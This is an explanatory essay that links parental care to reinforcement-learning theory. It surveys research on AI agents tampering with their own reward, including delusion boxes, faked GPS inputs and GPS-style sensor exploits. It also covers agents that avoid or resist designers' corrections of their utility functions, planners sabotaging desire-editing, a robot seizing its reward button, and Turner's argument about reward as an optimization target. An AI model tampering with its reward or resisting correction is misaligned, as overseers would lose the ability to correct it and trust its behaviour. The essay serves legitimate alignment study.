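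Experiments on monkeys suggest that learning a helpful act and performing it are partly separate. Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, discuss work by Basile and colleagues, who removed the anterior cingulate cortex in monkeys. The animals could no longer learn which new actions benefited others, but they kept performing the helpful actions they already knew. In human adolescents, learning for others also develops differently from learning for oneself. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* reports that older participants did better than younger ones when learning for an unknown person, but not when learning for themselves.

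### Learning to spare a stranger pain

Lockwood and colleagues' 2020 experiment used the two-step task to separate habit from planning. Moral decisions might involve more planning, since they seem to call for careful thought about consequences. But they might instead rely more on habit, since it could be useful to avoid harming people without working out the reasons each time.

Each participant first met the other person as a gloved hand waving from behind a door, so neither could tell the other's age or sex. The draw for roles always made the real participant the decider. Participants made 136 choices about shocks for themselves and 136 about shocks for the other person. Nobody got shocks in the scanner, but participants knew that each person would later receive a tenth of the shocks earned for them. The experimenters set each person's current at a level that person had rated 8 for pain.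 They analysed 9,792 choices from 36 participants.

The estimated weight on planning was 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. A separate analysis of when people repeated a choice suggested more model-free behaviour for the stranger but no clear reduction in planning. The difference came from choices made just after a shock. People were quicker to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves, even if the shock followed only from an unlucky transition and the choice was still the better one. Similarly, a parent might give up a harmless food for good because the baby happened to get a rash that afternoon.

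The obvious alternative explanation is that planning is tiring and people may not bother to do it for a stranger. Lockwood and colleagues argue against this because participants took as long over the stranger's trials as over their own, behaved no differently after trials without a shock, and rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own. These points are reasonable, though they accept that the explanation isn't ruled out. Planning also brings no advantage in this version of the task. Simulated planners and simulated habit learners collected about the same number of shocks, and participants collected about as many for themselves as for the stranger.

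People who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several others tended to be more model-free when choosing for the stranger, with a correlation of 0.37. This fits the idea that moral rules are habits. However, people whose moral judgments depended more on how much a victim would suffer were also more model-free on several measures, which fits that idea less well. Lockwood and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory, which is appropriate for a sample of 36 people.

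### Later experiments disagree

Navidi and colleagues used a newer task, designed by Wouter Kool and colleagues, in which planning earns more reward. Players chose between two spaceships, each with a fixed destination. There were two pairs of ships, and one ship from each pair flew to each planet. A model-based player who had just done well on the yellow planet would know which ship went there even when the other pair came up, but a model-free player had to learn about each pair separately.

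The 36 players in this experiment earned money for themselves in one round and for a stranger in the other. The stranger sat a metre away throughout and rated their play. Players planned about equally in both rounds, scoring 0.360 on the planning measure for themselves and 0.364 for the stranger. A small difference in model-free control was statistically significant, but the authors set it aside because most players relied mainly on planning. They seem to have dismissed it a little too quickly, since Lockwood and colleagues had found their effect in model-free control. Being watched may also have made players try equally hard in both rounds.

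Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, ran a similar spaceship task with 92 adults in Hong Kong, where the beneficiary was an anonymous future participant. This time people planned less for the other person, with an average weight on planning of 0.24 compared with 0.37 for themselves. The weight on model-free values was the same for both, but those values changed more slowly when the rewards went to someone else. As a result, players won fewer points for the beneficiary than for themselves, about 624 on average compared with 662.

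In both this experiment and the one with shocks, the balance shifted away from planning when a stranger was affected, but apparently for different reasons. Participants who might hurt someone reacted more strongly to the last outcome, while those who could win points for someone seem to have made less effort. Huang and colleagues favour the effort explanation, which fits their finding that people who divided money more generously showed a smaller gap, though generosity accounted for only about 5% of the variation between people (r = −0.23).

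Generosity doesn't seem to make people plan more in general. *Proselfs depend more on model-based than model-free learning* (2023) tested students on a task that affected nobody else, and found that the more selfish students relied more on planning and the more generous ones on model-free learning. A person can rely on habit and still treat a stranger's interests almost like their own.

People therefore use both habit and planning when their choices affect others, but the balance varies with the task and with who benefits. It might differ again for a parent. Participants in these experiments chose for strangers, over about an hour, with a few points or brief shocks at stake. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may plan more for a partner or sibling because they know what that person likes. A parent has had years to learn what helps a particular child, which should make planning easier,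 but has also repeated the same bedtime routine hundreds of times, which should strengthen habit.

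## Theories of planning agents that can tamper with their own reward, 2011 to 2021

A parent who plans can foresee what the pill would do, but whether they take it also depends on how they score the futures they foresee. They could score them by how they themselves will feel or by how the child will fare. Computer scientists faced the same choice when they asked what a very capable AI system would do if it could tamper with its own reward. They could write each way of scoring as a formula and work out what the system would choose, which nobody can do for a real parent.

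### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. All of the agent's observations pass through the box. The box initially leaves them unchanged, but with each action the agent can also reprogram the box.

One of the agents they considered is a reinforcement learner. Each of its observations includes a reward between 0 and 1, and it picks the actions that it expects to bring the most reward over a fixed number of future steps. It uses the box because it can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens outside, and no other strategy can earn more than that.

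The agent can prefer using the box before it is certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P is above 1/(2 − r). An agent that can earn 0.5 without the box will switch by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that can earn 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sure enough, so doing well at the real task only delays the switch.

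Ring and Orseau compare this tampering with human drug use, but point out that the agent has to change only its reward, so it can go on observing and reasoning as clearly as before. A father in that position would know that his baby was crying next door and feel wonderful anyway. If other things in the world could rewrite the agent's program, Ring and Orseau expect the agent to behave like one whose only task is to survive, because its easy reward would end if it didn't.

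An agent can misuse the box even if it doesn't seek reward. Their goal-seeking agent judges success only from its observations, so it fakes them whenever that is quicker than reaching the goal. A parent whose goal was to see a smiling child would take the pill for the same reason. Only their knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn much about the rest of the world from a box it programmed itself.

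### Hibbard's dogs

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to avoid the delusion box, partly by introspection. He could not see or hear his dogs, but he used his mental model of the house to judge that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. If he watched a film that evening, it would fool his senses, but he would use it to update his picture of a make-believe world, not the real one.

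His proposed agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. One of his examples amounts to watching a switch that takes a random position and keeps it for four steps before the next random draw. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. It could also make itself see whatever it likes, but it would then lose track of the real switch and average 0.5, so it leaves its observations unaltered.

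This agent avoids delusion because it needs information to get what it wants, not because it values truth for its own sake. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had finished learning would gain nothing from further observation. Likewise, a parent who wanted only the child's good would refuse the pill because the child would suffer, but would have no objection to a comforting illusion that made no difference to the child.

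Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give formulas for both kinds of agent. In words, they are:

value of an action to a reward maximizer = sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome) × (reward expected in it)

value of an action to a utility agent = sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome) × (how good the outcome is)

The utility agent's formula doesn't include reward, so the agent gains nothing by faking reward. Everitt and Hutter connect this to Nozick's experience machine, which they think a reward maximizer would enter but a utility agent would not.

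The disadvantage of a utility agent is that somebody has to specify how good each outcome is. Designers can do this for chess, but it is much harder for something as vague as making people happy. Hibbard's agent starts with a description, such as a person's name and photograph, and has to find a match in its learned model, which may not contain one. Hibbard suggests that people do something similar when they learn about the world and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers. But he doesn't explain how a brain makes the attachment, which is the part that matters for parental care.

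### Agents that can change what they want

The pill changes what a parent believes. Another drug might change what a parent wants, so that a father who took it would be content no matter what happened to his daughter. Hibbard (2013) gives a similar example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He avoids methamphetamine because addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his wife, which he cares about now.

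In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed the equivalent problem for a chess-playing agent that can use a bug to replace its utility function with one that gives everything the top score. They found that whether the agent does this depends on which utility function it uses to score the future, and on whether it foresees how the change would affect its play.

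Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of chess-playing agent that could change their own utility function to give every position the highest score. The "hedonistic" agent makes the change because it scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. The "ignorant" agent uses its present function but assumes that changing itself won't affect how it plays. It expects no gain or loss from the change, so it might make it by accident. The "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but it predicts that it would play worse chess after the change, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any change it makes to itself will leave its behaviour just as good by its original utility function.

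In the same way, a realistic father refuses the drug because he foresees that it would make him stop looking after his daughter, and he cares about that now. But the same reasoning would protect bad desires. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. A father who wants his daughter to become a tennis champion might likewise refuse counselling that would make him care whether she enjoys tennis.

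Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can refrain from tampering with its reward function without also defending it against changes. In their example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

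A standard reward maximizer uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and then collects everything. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because it foresees that a corrected function would make it stop. If the agent instead plans as though its current function will always guide it, it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. It walks past the user while working, gets the correction, and collects diamonds.

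This last agent is much like the "ignorant" one from 2016. Failing to account for changes in itself was a defect when the danger was accidental damage, but it is useful when designers may need to correct their mistakes. People seem to fall somewhere between guarding their values and ignoring changes to them. Most parents would resist a drug that made them indifferent to their children, but do little to stop ordinary experience from changing what they want for them.

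The result holds only if the reward function scores states of the world, not itself, and affects the world only through what the agent does. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it so that they trust the agent to cooperate. Similarly, a father might want to become more patient so that his partner will trust him alone with the baby.

### False inputs and true predictions

A parent who would never tamper with their own desires might still take the pill, since it leaves those desires intact and gives the parent false information. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their 2016 theorem doesn't cover this case. Their chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report good results when it isn't winning. The 2019 paper treats false inputs as a separate problem and gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses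 it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

One remedy in that paper develops Hibbard's idea by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. The agent judges the future with the predictive model it has now. A mother's present model predicts that if she takes the pill, her son will suffer while she believes he is well. Her score depends on the suffering she now predicts, so the false belief that the pill guarantees doesn't improve it.

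This helps with the earlier worry that empathic reward depends on belief. A mother can get reward whenever she believes that her son is well, and still not plan to acquire false beliefs about him, as long as she evaluates her plans using her present model and present desires. Those desires must also be about her son. If her desire is instead to believe that he is well, her present model will correctly predict that the pill would satisfy her.

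Not everyone accepted that clever agents would leave their rewards alone. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy reviewed the proposals and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving agents above a certain capacity. The later theorems narrow this disagreement but don't end it. They describe idealized agents whose designers have already chosen how to score the future, and a parent has no designer to make that choice.

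### The pill test under three scoring rules

Suppose a mother can take nothing, take a calming pill that cheers her up but makes her a little less attentive, or take the deceptive pill from the pill test. The numbers in the table are invented. The welfare and reward columns show her predictions for an average day, from 0 to 10.

| Option | Child's welfare | Mother's reward signal | Welfare plus half of reward |
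|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 8 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Calming pill | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Deceptive pill | 1 | 10 | 6 |

If she scores each future by the reward signal she predicts, she takes the deceptive pill. If she applies a present desire for her child's welfare to the world she predicts, she takes nothing. If her present desires include her child's welfare and, at half the weight, her own feelings, she takes the calming pill. (Feelings and reward signals can come apart, as Berridge's experiments on wanting and liking suggest, but treating them as equal keeps the example simple.)

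The parent is a model-based planner in all three cases, with the same model of the world and the same predictions, so we can't tell which pill a parent would take just from knowing that the parent plans.

She refuses the deceptive pill across a wide range of weights, w, on her own feelings. Taking nothing scores 8 + 5w and the deceptive pill scores 1 + 10w, so if those are her only options, she refuses the pill as long as w is below 1.4. She could therefore care somewhat more about a point of her own reward than about a point of her child's welfare and still pass the test. If the calming pill is also available, she prefers it to taking nothing once w is above 1/3, and prefers the deceptive pill to both only when w is above 3.

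A mother who cares only about reward could also pass the test if she is short-sighted enough. Suppose that agreeing to the deceptive pill feels so terrible that she loses 20 points of reward today, but that she then gains 5 extra points on every later day. With a daily discount factor γ, the later gains total 5γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 they total 45, so she takes the pill. At γ = 0.7 they total less than 12, so she refuses, though she has no concern for the child. A refusal is better evidence of care if the parent also makes sacrifices for distant rewards, since that rules out extreme short-sightedness.

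### A planner and a process that edits its desires

The table takes the mother's scoring rule as given, but a real parent has to learn one. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes how that might happen. Steven Byrnes thinks that human brains learn roughly this way and that AGI builders might copy the method.

In Byrnes's account, the learner cannot query its reward function about an event that hasn't happened. People who expect not to enjoy a film the second time may like it even more, but they can find out only by watching it again. So even a planner that tried to score futures by their reward would have to rely on a learned estimate of that reward.

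Byrnes divides the learner into a planner and a simple process that edits the planner's desires to match the reward signal. The planner starts with no desires and chooses whatever best satisfies the ones it later acquires. The editing process, which Byrnes calls a demon, only corrects mismatches using rules of thumb. It does not understand the world, what the desires mean, or what determines the reward.

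Suppose a father who has enjoyed bathing his baby thinks of taking her swimming. His planner gives the idea 10 points, so they go. The water is cold, the baby screams, and the reward is −5. The idea was 15 points too attractive, so the editing process lowers the value of whatever is on his mind, such as the pool and the cold water. If it corrects a tenth of the mismatch, the idea of swimming falls to 8.5. The following week his planner compares 8.5 for the pool with 9 for the park, and they go to the park. He chose it because he now likes the idea of it better, and he may not have thought about reward at all.

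Byrnes describes the two parts together as a reward-maximizing agent, and the planner alone as an agent driven by desires. People who disagree about whether parents seek reward may therefore be describing different things. The argument that reward shapes care without becoming its goal applies to the planner. "Maximizing" overstates what even the whole system does, since the process can correct a desire only after the father has tried something and gives him no information about rewards he has never encountered.

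The process can also produce conflicting desires. The same plan may appeal to a person or repel them, depending on how they think of it. The father might like the pool as an hour with his daughter but dislike it as an hour in cold water. This could partly explain why answers about pills and experience machines change so much with the wording. A worn-out parent might briefly like the sound of "never worrying again" and still be horrified by "leaving her to suffer".

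A planner that understands its own workings can also have desires about the process that edits its desires. Byrnes expects it to sabotage that process by default, because new desires would interfere with its present ones, unless it has come to approve of the editing. He wants AI systems to approve of it so that people can keep correcting them. Similarly, a parent who wants to keep their love for their children from fading might turn down a job that would mean seeing them only at weekends.

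### Why a weak wireheading drive is more likely than a strong one

In the table's terms, a mother with a strong wireheading drive scores everything by the reward column, while a mother with a weak drive gives reward some weight alongside other things. Byrnes expects the weak drive because the editing process raises the value of whatever the person is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives. Sometimes that will be the reward itself, but over the years food, friends and the child will have gained value too. A strong drive would require all of those to end up with no value of their own.

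How weak the drive is depends partly on timing, because the reward signal usually comes too late to get much credit. Anticipation could change this. If a father remembers last night's happiness as he climbs the stairs to his baby, the thought of feeling good comes before the baby's laugh and can get some of the credit.

Whether a parent comes to want reward itself may also depend on what Byrnes calls priors, such as the brain's possible bias towards simple sensory cues, though he says he is still confused about how this works. "The reward signal in my brain" is an abstract idea, so such a bias should make people unlikely to want it. A warm feeling in the chest is much simpler. The bias might therefore keep a parent from wanting reward as a neuroscientist would describe it, but not from wanting to feel good.

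Byrnes doesn't think these tendencies are enough to make an AI system safe. He suggests that designers might find the concept of reward inside the system's model and fix its desirability at neutral. He also advises against controlling a robot with a reward button, though he thinks it is an open question whether the robot would try to seize the button.

Ring and Orseau define an agent that plans for reward, and their reinforcement learner always uses the delusion box once it is sure enough of it. Byrnes asks whether training with reward would produce such an agent, which is a different question, so the two accounts don't conflict. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly argued that such analyses probably don't apply directly to agents trained by reinforcement learning, but can apply to planners designed to maximize reward.

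### Blocking, with numbers

The remaining consideration, "finders keepers", is easiest to check with arithmetic. Psychologists usually model blocking with a rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. It is simpler than the temporal-difference update because it leaves out the value of later situations:

change in a cue's value = learning rate × (reward − total value of all cues present)

All the cues present share a single prediction error, so a cue can gain value only if the others have left some of the reward unpredicted.

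Suppose a son's smile has come before a reward of 1 so many times that its value has reached 1. Suppose also that his mother then starts to notice her own reward signal, perhaps as a warm glow, early enough for the glow to get credit. The glow starts with a value of 0. At the next smile, the prediction error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the glow gains no value. It will gain none after a thousand more smiles either, although it is present at every reward. This is blocking, which Pearce and Hall (1980) treat as a subtler example of ordinary learning levelling off, where further pairings of a cue with its outcome also add nothing.

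The order of learning matters a lot. If she had noticed both cues from the beginning and the learning rates were equal, each would have ended up with a value of 0.5. Parents presumably respond to a baby's face well before they reflect on their own feelings about the baby, which would favour the smile. But someone who had spent years longing for the feeling of being a parent might have learned to value the glow first.

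If the smile is still gaining value when the glow appears, the glow gains a little too. *Rescorla-Wagner Model*, a university worksheet, includes an exercise with suitable numbers. The established cue starts at 0.8 with a learning rate of 0.5, and the new cue starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.2. If the smile is the established cue and the glow is the new one, the first error is 0.2, which raises the smile to 0.9 and the glow to 0.04. The second error is only 0.06. The values eventually settle at about 0.94 for the smile and 0.06 for the glow, and the glow's small value is a simple example of a weak wireheading drive.

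### When the smile predicts imperfectly

Blocking protects the smile's value much less if the smile predicts reward unreliably. Suppose four smiles out of five bring a reward of 1, and the fifth is a stiff smile for the camera that leaves the mother unmoved. The smile's value starts at 0.8, its average reward. The glow's value starts at 0, and the glow is present only when the reward comes. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both, the values change as follows.

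| Smiles since she noticed the glow | Value of the smile | Value of the glow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

Each stiff smile lowers the value of smiles but not of the glow, which was absent. The next sincere smile then brings more reward than the two cues predict, and the resulting increase in value is split between them. If this continues long enough, the smile's value falls to 0 and the glow's rises to 1. A mother who learned only by this rule would end up wanting the glow and not caring about the smile.

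However, the new cue doesn't have to be a feeling. Any cue that accompanies the sincere smiles but not the stiff ones would get the same credit, such as the crinkles around her son's eyes or the thought that he is really enjoying himself. If she learns to value that thought first, it will predict the reward perfectly and prevent the glow from getting credit. An unreliable smile can therefore lead her to value either her own feelings or what the smile is supposed to indicate. Timing makes the second more likely, since she sees her son's face before she feels the glow.

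A drug can give a mother more reward than all the cues from her son predict. If those cues together predict a reward of 1 and the drug raises the reward to 3, the prediction error is 2, and both the drug and the feeling it gives her can gain value from that error. Blocking doesn't prevent this, so "finders keepers" is a reason to expect that her care will survive ordinary life with her son, but not that it will survive repeated use of the drug.

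Blocking also does not solve the earlier problem that true and false beliefs about a child bring the same reward. In the example, the reward was missing only when the mother could tell that her son's smile was stiff. If he had faked a smile well enough to fool her, there would have been no error to correct.

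## Alex Turner's argument of 2022 that reward is not the goal of a trained agent

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner pursues reward because its designers wrote reward into the formula it plans with. Most AI systems instead get their behaviour from training, and nobody directly specifies what they will pursue. Alex Turner, who has a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, once believed that training with reward would usually produce an agent whose main goal is reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that it usually will not. One of his main examples is people, whom reward has shaped but who mostly care about other things.

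### The two theses

For Turner, a reward optimizer is an agent that reliably chooses reward over the finished task and gets a lot of reward. It does not have to represent reward internally or search for ways to get it. A parent who always accepted offers like the pill would be a reward optimizer, even if they had never thought about reward.

Turner's first thesis is that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a large neural network with reward, will not produce agents that value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". A counterexample would have to value reward in both ways. A mother who cares about her child's welfare and gives her own feelings half as much weight does not qualify, because reward is not her primary value.

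Turner's second thesis is that reward is a tool for changing the learner, not a measure of how good an outcome is. Researchers often treat it as a measure, as if 10 points for a clean room meant that a clean room was worth 10. If a baby's laugh produces twice as much reward in a father as the baby's nap does, he may learn how to make the baby laugh faster than he learns how to get the baby to nap, but he need not conclude that laughs matter twice as much. Turner therefore advises AI designers to ask what each reward will teach instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize.

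The second thesis is safer because it holds for any algorithm that uses reward to make small changes to the learner. Turner accepts that the first might depend on the algorithm.

### Pizza and a robot that picks up rubbish

In Turner's example, you go out for pizza with friends, and the taste of the first bite produces reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as expecting a fun evening, knowing that the shop is nearby, taking out your wallet and lifting the slice. None of these is about reward. If you had also thought about reward on the walk, those thoughts would have been strengthened too, but so would your thoughts about things in the world, such as the shop and the menu.

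In his other example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something anybody would want. If the robot works out that pressing the button updates its network, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, since past presses strengthened its routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish, not routines for getting the button pressed.

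Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot might seize the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. That could be dangerous, but the robot would not be doing it out of a desire for reward. A father who pulled the wires out of his own brain so that nobody could press his button would not be seeking pleasure either.

The new name suits the robot better than the father. In people, the reward signal often comes with pleasure, and people do want pleasure.

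Turner also considers why a beginner wouldn't think "binning rubbish leads to reward" and have that thought strengthened. He replies that if the robot works in a blue room, one could equally ask why it doesn't think "binning rubbish leads to blue walls". This reply is fair for a learner that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model has processed a lot of text about reward before anyone trains it with reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed that case. In 2025 he conceded that such a model could have thoughts about reward early on, and that training on human ratings may well reinforce them. Similarly, new parents have usually heard for years that children bring joy.

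### One policy-gradient step

Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever led to it comes from a family of algorithms called policy gradients. The simplest is REINFORCE, which adjusts the weights of a network after each attempt at a task:

change in a weight = learning rate × reward × (how fast the log-probability of the chosen action rises with that weight)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot can either pick up an object or ignore it. Its network has three inputs, each 1 if active and 0 if inactive: rubbish is in view, the wall is blue, and the robot is representing future reward. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score. The chance that the robot picks up the object is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which starts at 0.5 because all the weights start at 0.

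The robot sees rubbish in the blue room, has no representation of reward, and happens to pick the rubbish up. The last factor in the rule is 1 minus the chance of the action, or 0.5, for an active input, and 0 for an inactive one. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 2, the weight on each active input rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| | Before | After a reward of 2 | After a reward of 4 instead |
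|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "rubbish in view" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight on "blue wall" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight on "future reward" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of picking up rubbish | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Reward enters the calculation only as a multiplier. Doubling the reward doubles the weight changes, but the network never receives it as an input. The robot differs in this from Ring and Orseau's agent, which received its reward as part of every observation. The weight on "future reward" stays at 0 however large the reward is, because that input was inactive. If it had been active, its weight would have risen to 0.5 like the others.

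Like the lamp at the cot, the blue wall gets undeserved credit until the robot practises in other rooms, where there is rubbish but no blue wall. Turner acknowledges that variety also has a disadvantage, because it can favour future reward over any single task. Suppose the robot practises ten different tasks ten times each and represents future reward every time. Each task's own input gets ten updates, while "future reward" gets a hundred. A parent's life is similarly varied, since pizza, a promotion and a baby's laugh all feel good. Turner answers that the same training also strengthens doing the tasks, which is true, but the robot could still learn to pursue reward.

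The mathematics also supports the idea that credit goes to what came before the reward. The basic formula weights every action in an attempt by the total reward, including actions the robot took after the reward. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from a course on reinforcement learning, proves that the terms linking actions to earlier rewards average out to zero, so a programmer can leave them out. If the robot bins a can, gets its reward and then turns left, turning left earns no credit for that reward on average.

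This small network oversimplifies Turner's claim. His essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it, but in a November 2022 correction he wrote that this is not true in general. He now describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In a deep network, an update can also build something new, though Turner expects it to build mostly on existing concepts. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals.

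The update rule shows that a policy can earn reward without pursuing it, but it does not rule out a policy that does pursue reward, because REINFORCE would strengthen that policy too. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later clarified that he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in AI models, and that this is compatible with the essay's main point.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the training process with the policy it produces. Turner reports that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio told an alignment workshop that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward. A commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible, which is a reasonable description of REINFORCE. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant what the trained policies would do. Byrnes makes the same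 distinction when he divides the brain into a planner and a process that edits the planner's desires.

### Theorems about optimal policies

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. His example is value iteration, which keeps a table of the value of every situation and repeatedly passes each situation's value back to the situations that lead to it. Suppose an extremely rewarding drug is available on the other side of the world. After enough rounds, its value reaches where you are now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that is 50 steps away adds about 5 to your present situation's value. If nothing closer is worth as much, the best policy is to travel to the drug.

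Turner argues that if the theorems applied to people, our own learning algorithm could force us to become drug addicts. They don't apply, because real learners never try every action. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so practical agents explore selectively and may never explore wireheading.

A learner can still find reward by accident, as Olds's rats did when they stepped on the pedal. Turner accepts that if a robot bumped the reward button early in training, it would become more likely to press it again. He recommends keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing it would do, and keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib for the same reason. Whether a learner comes to seek reward therefore depends partly on what it encounters first.

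The reply about exploration is also weaker for an agent that plans. A father can learn that heroin is intensely pleasurable by reading about it, without trying it. If he still avoids heroin, it must be because of what he already cares about.

### Evolution and selection for reward

Another objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner thinks the same argument would wrongly imply that animals try to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness, because evolution selected for it. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly how well an organism passes on its genes, including the copies carried by relatives. Yet many couples use contraception, and adoptive parents can love a child who carries none of their genes.

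He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably comes with it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training then equally favours agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want to reach red things. On this evidence alone, there is no reason to expect an agent that wants reward more than either of the others.

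The comparison with evolution shows that being selected for X does not imply wanting X. It is less useful for predicting what AI systems will want, because for nearly all of evolutionary history no animal had a concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal, whereas a capable AI may well have a concept of reward.

The point about red objects also requires the reward and the task to coincide in training. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts, the person at the button is fooled 20 times by rubbish hidden under a rug. A robot that wants a clean room gets 980 rewards, while one that wants the button pressed can get all 1,000, so selection slightly favours the second. This doesn't guarantee that a desire for reward will develop, since learning can instead produce a desire to hide rubbish under rugs. Parents face similar mismatches, such as when a child smiles more at sweets than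 at dinner.

### Why people rarely wirehead

Turner suggests that people learn through reward to care about things such as dogs, and that they then reject wireheading because of these values. A woman who cares about her dog can foresee that she would stop walking it if she wireheaded, so she refuses. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, including keeping rooms clean. Turner expects an agent to start caring about something that has accompanied reward before it could come to care mainly about reward.

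Everitt and colleagues had already proved something similar for their "realistic" chess agent, but they gave that agent its utility function. Turner adds a claim about how learners get values worth protecting, and that is the claim that needs evidence. It also matters that the woman loved the dog before anyone offered her the wire. If the offer had come first, she might have had no reason to refuse it.

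The rarity of wireheading only modestly supports Turner's explanation, because few people have been offered a lever like the one Olds gave his rats, and most drugs are illegal, expensive or quick to cause misery.

### The shard theory of human values

Later in 2022, Pope and Turner proposed a wider theory of where human values come from. As CHAI summarizes it, reinforcement forms "shards", influences on a person's decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, the reward from a friend's smiles builds up a "friendship-shard".

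Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner compare how they combine to bidding. A toddler's juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice, and other shards may bid against those plans. A baby's cry at three in the morning might activate a shard in the father that bids for getting up, while another bids for staying in bed. He could also have a pleasure-seeking shard among many others, which would give him the weak wireheading drive that Byrnes expects.

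If this is right, a parent's care is less unified than the scoring rules for the three pills imply. A father could be devoted to his daughter at bedtime and hardly notice her when he is on his phone. His answer to the pill question would depend on which shards the wording activated. The theory fits the large effects of wording in surveys about the experience machine, but it would fit almost any pattern of answers unless researchers could predict which shards a question will activate.

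*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collects these essays with others, including one in which Turner argues that the genome cannot directly encode most human values. A person's concept of "my daughter" forms through learning, in a place in the brain that no gene can specify beforehand. Genes therefore can't attach love directly to that concept, but they can build drives that respond to simpler things, such as a baby's cry, and the love can then develop through learning.

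One reader objected that biases and political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner answered that mathematical ability seems to be heritable too, although evolution presumably never wired mathematics into the brain. Genes could instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. This answer is plausible, but it implies that genes could also influence how readily someone comes to love a child, so reward need not explain all the differences between parents.

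### Turner's concessions

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner concedes that some people value reward strongly, though not exclusively, and that many seem to value it weakly. He calls this the strongest remaining evidence that trained agents could come to value reward for its own sake, because people are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant ways. He expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values about reward.

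In a footnote, Turner imagines offering someone who is about to eat pizza a choice between the pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure alone. He thinks most people would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This is a significant concession, because the choice closely resembles the one that defines a reward optimizer. Turner adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error in the brain, so a person who chooses the pleasure may not be choosing the reward signal. This distinction matters little for parents, though, since a father who took the pill for the pleasure would still be abandoning his child.

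The 2023 note on model-free learning limits the essay to policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. But Turner writes in the body of the essay that he had also considered a few model-based designs and thinks the main lessons carry over, though the design would affect which values develop. The note matters for parents because they plan, and Gwern Branwen and Seth Herd later disputed whether the argument holds for learners that plan. Turner still holds his conclusion, and in 2025 he argued that reward hacking by language models does not refute it.

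### Why a child might differ from pizza

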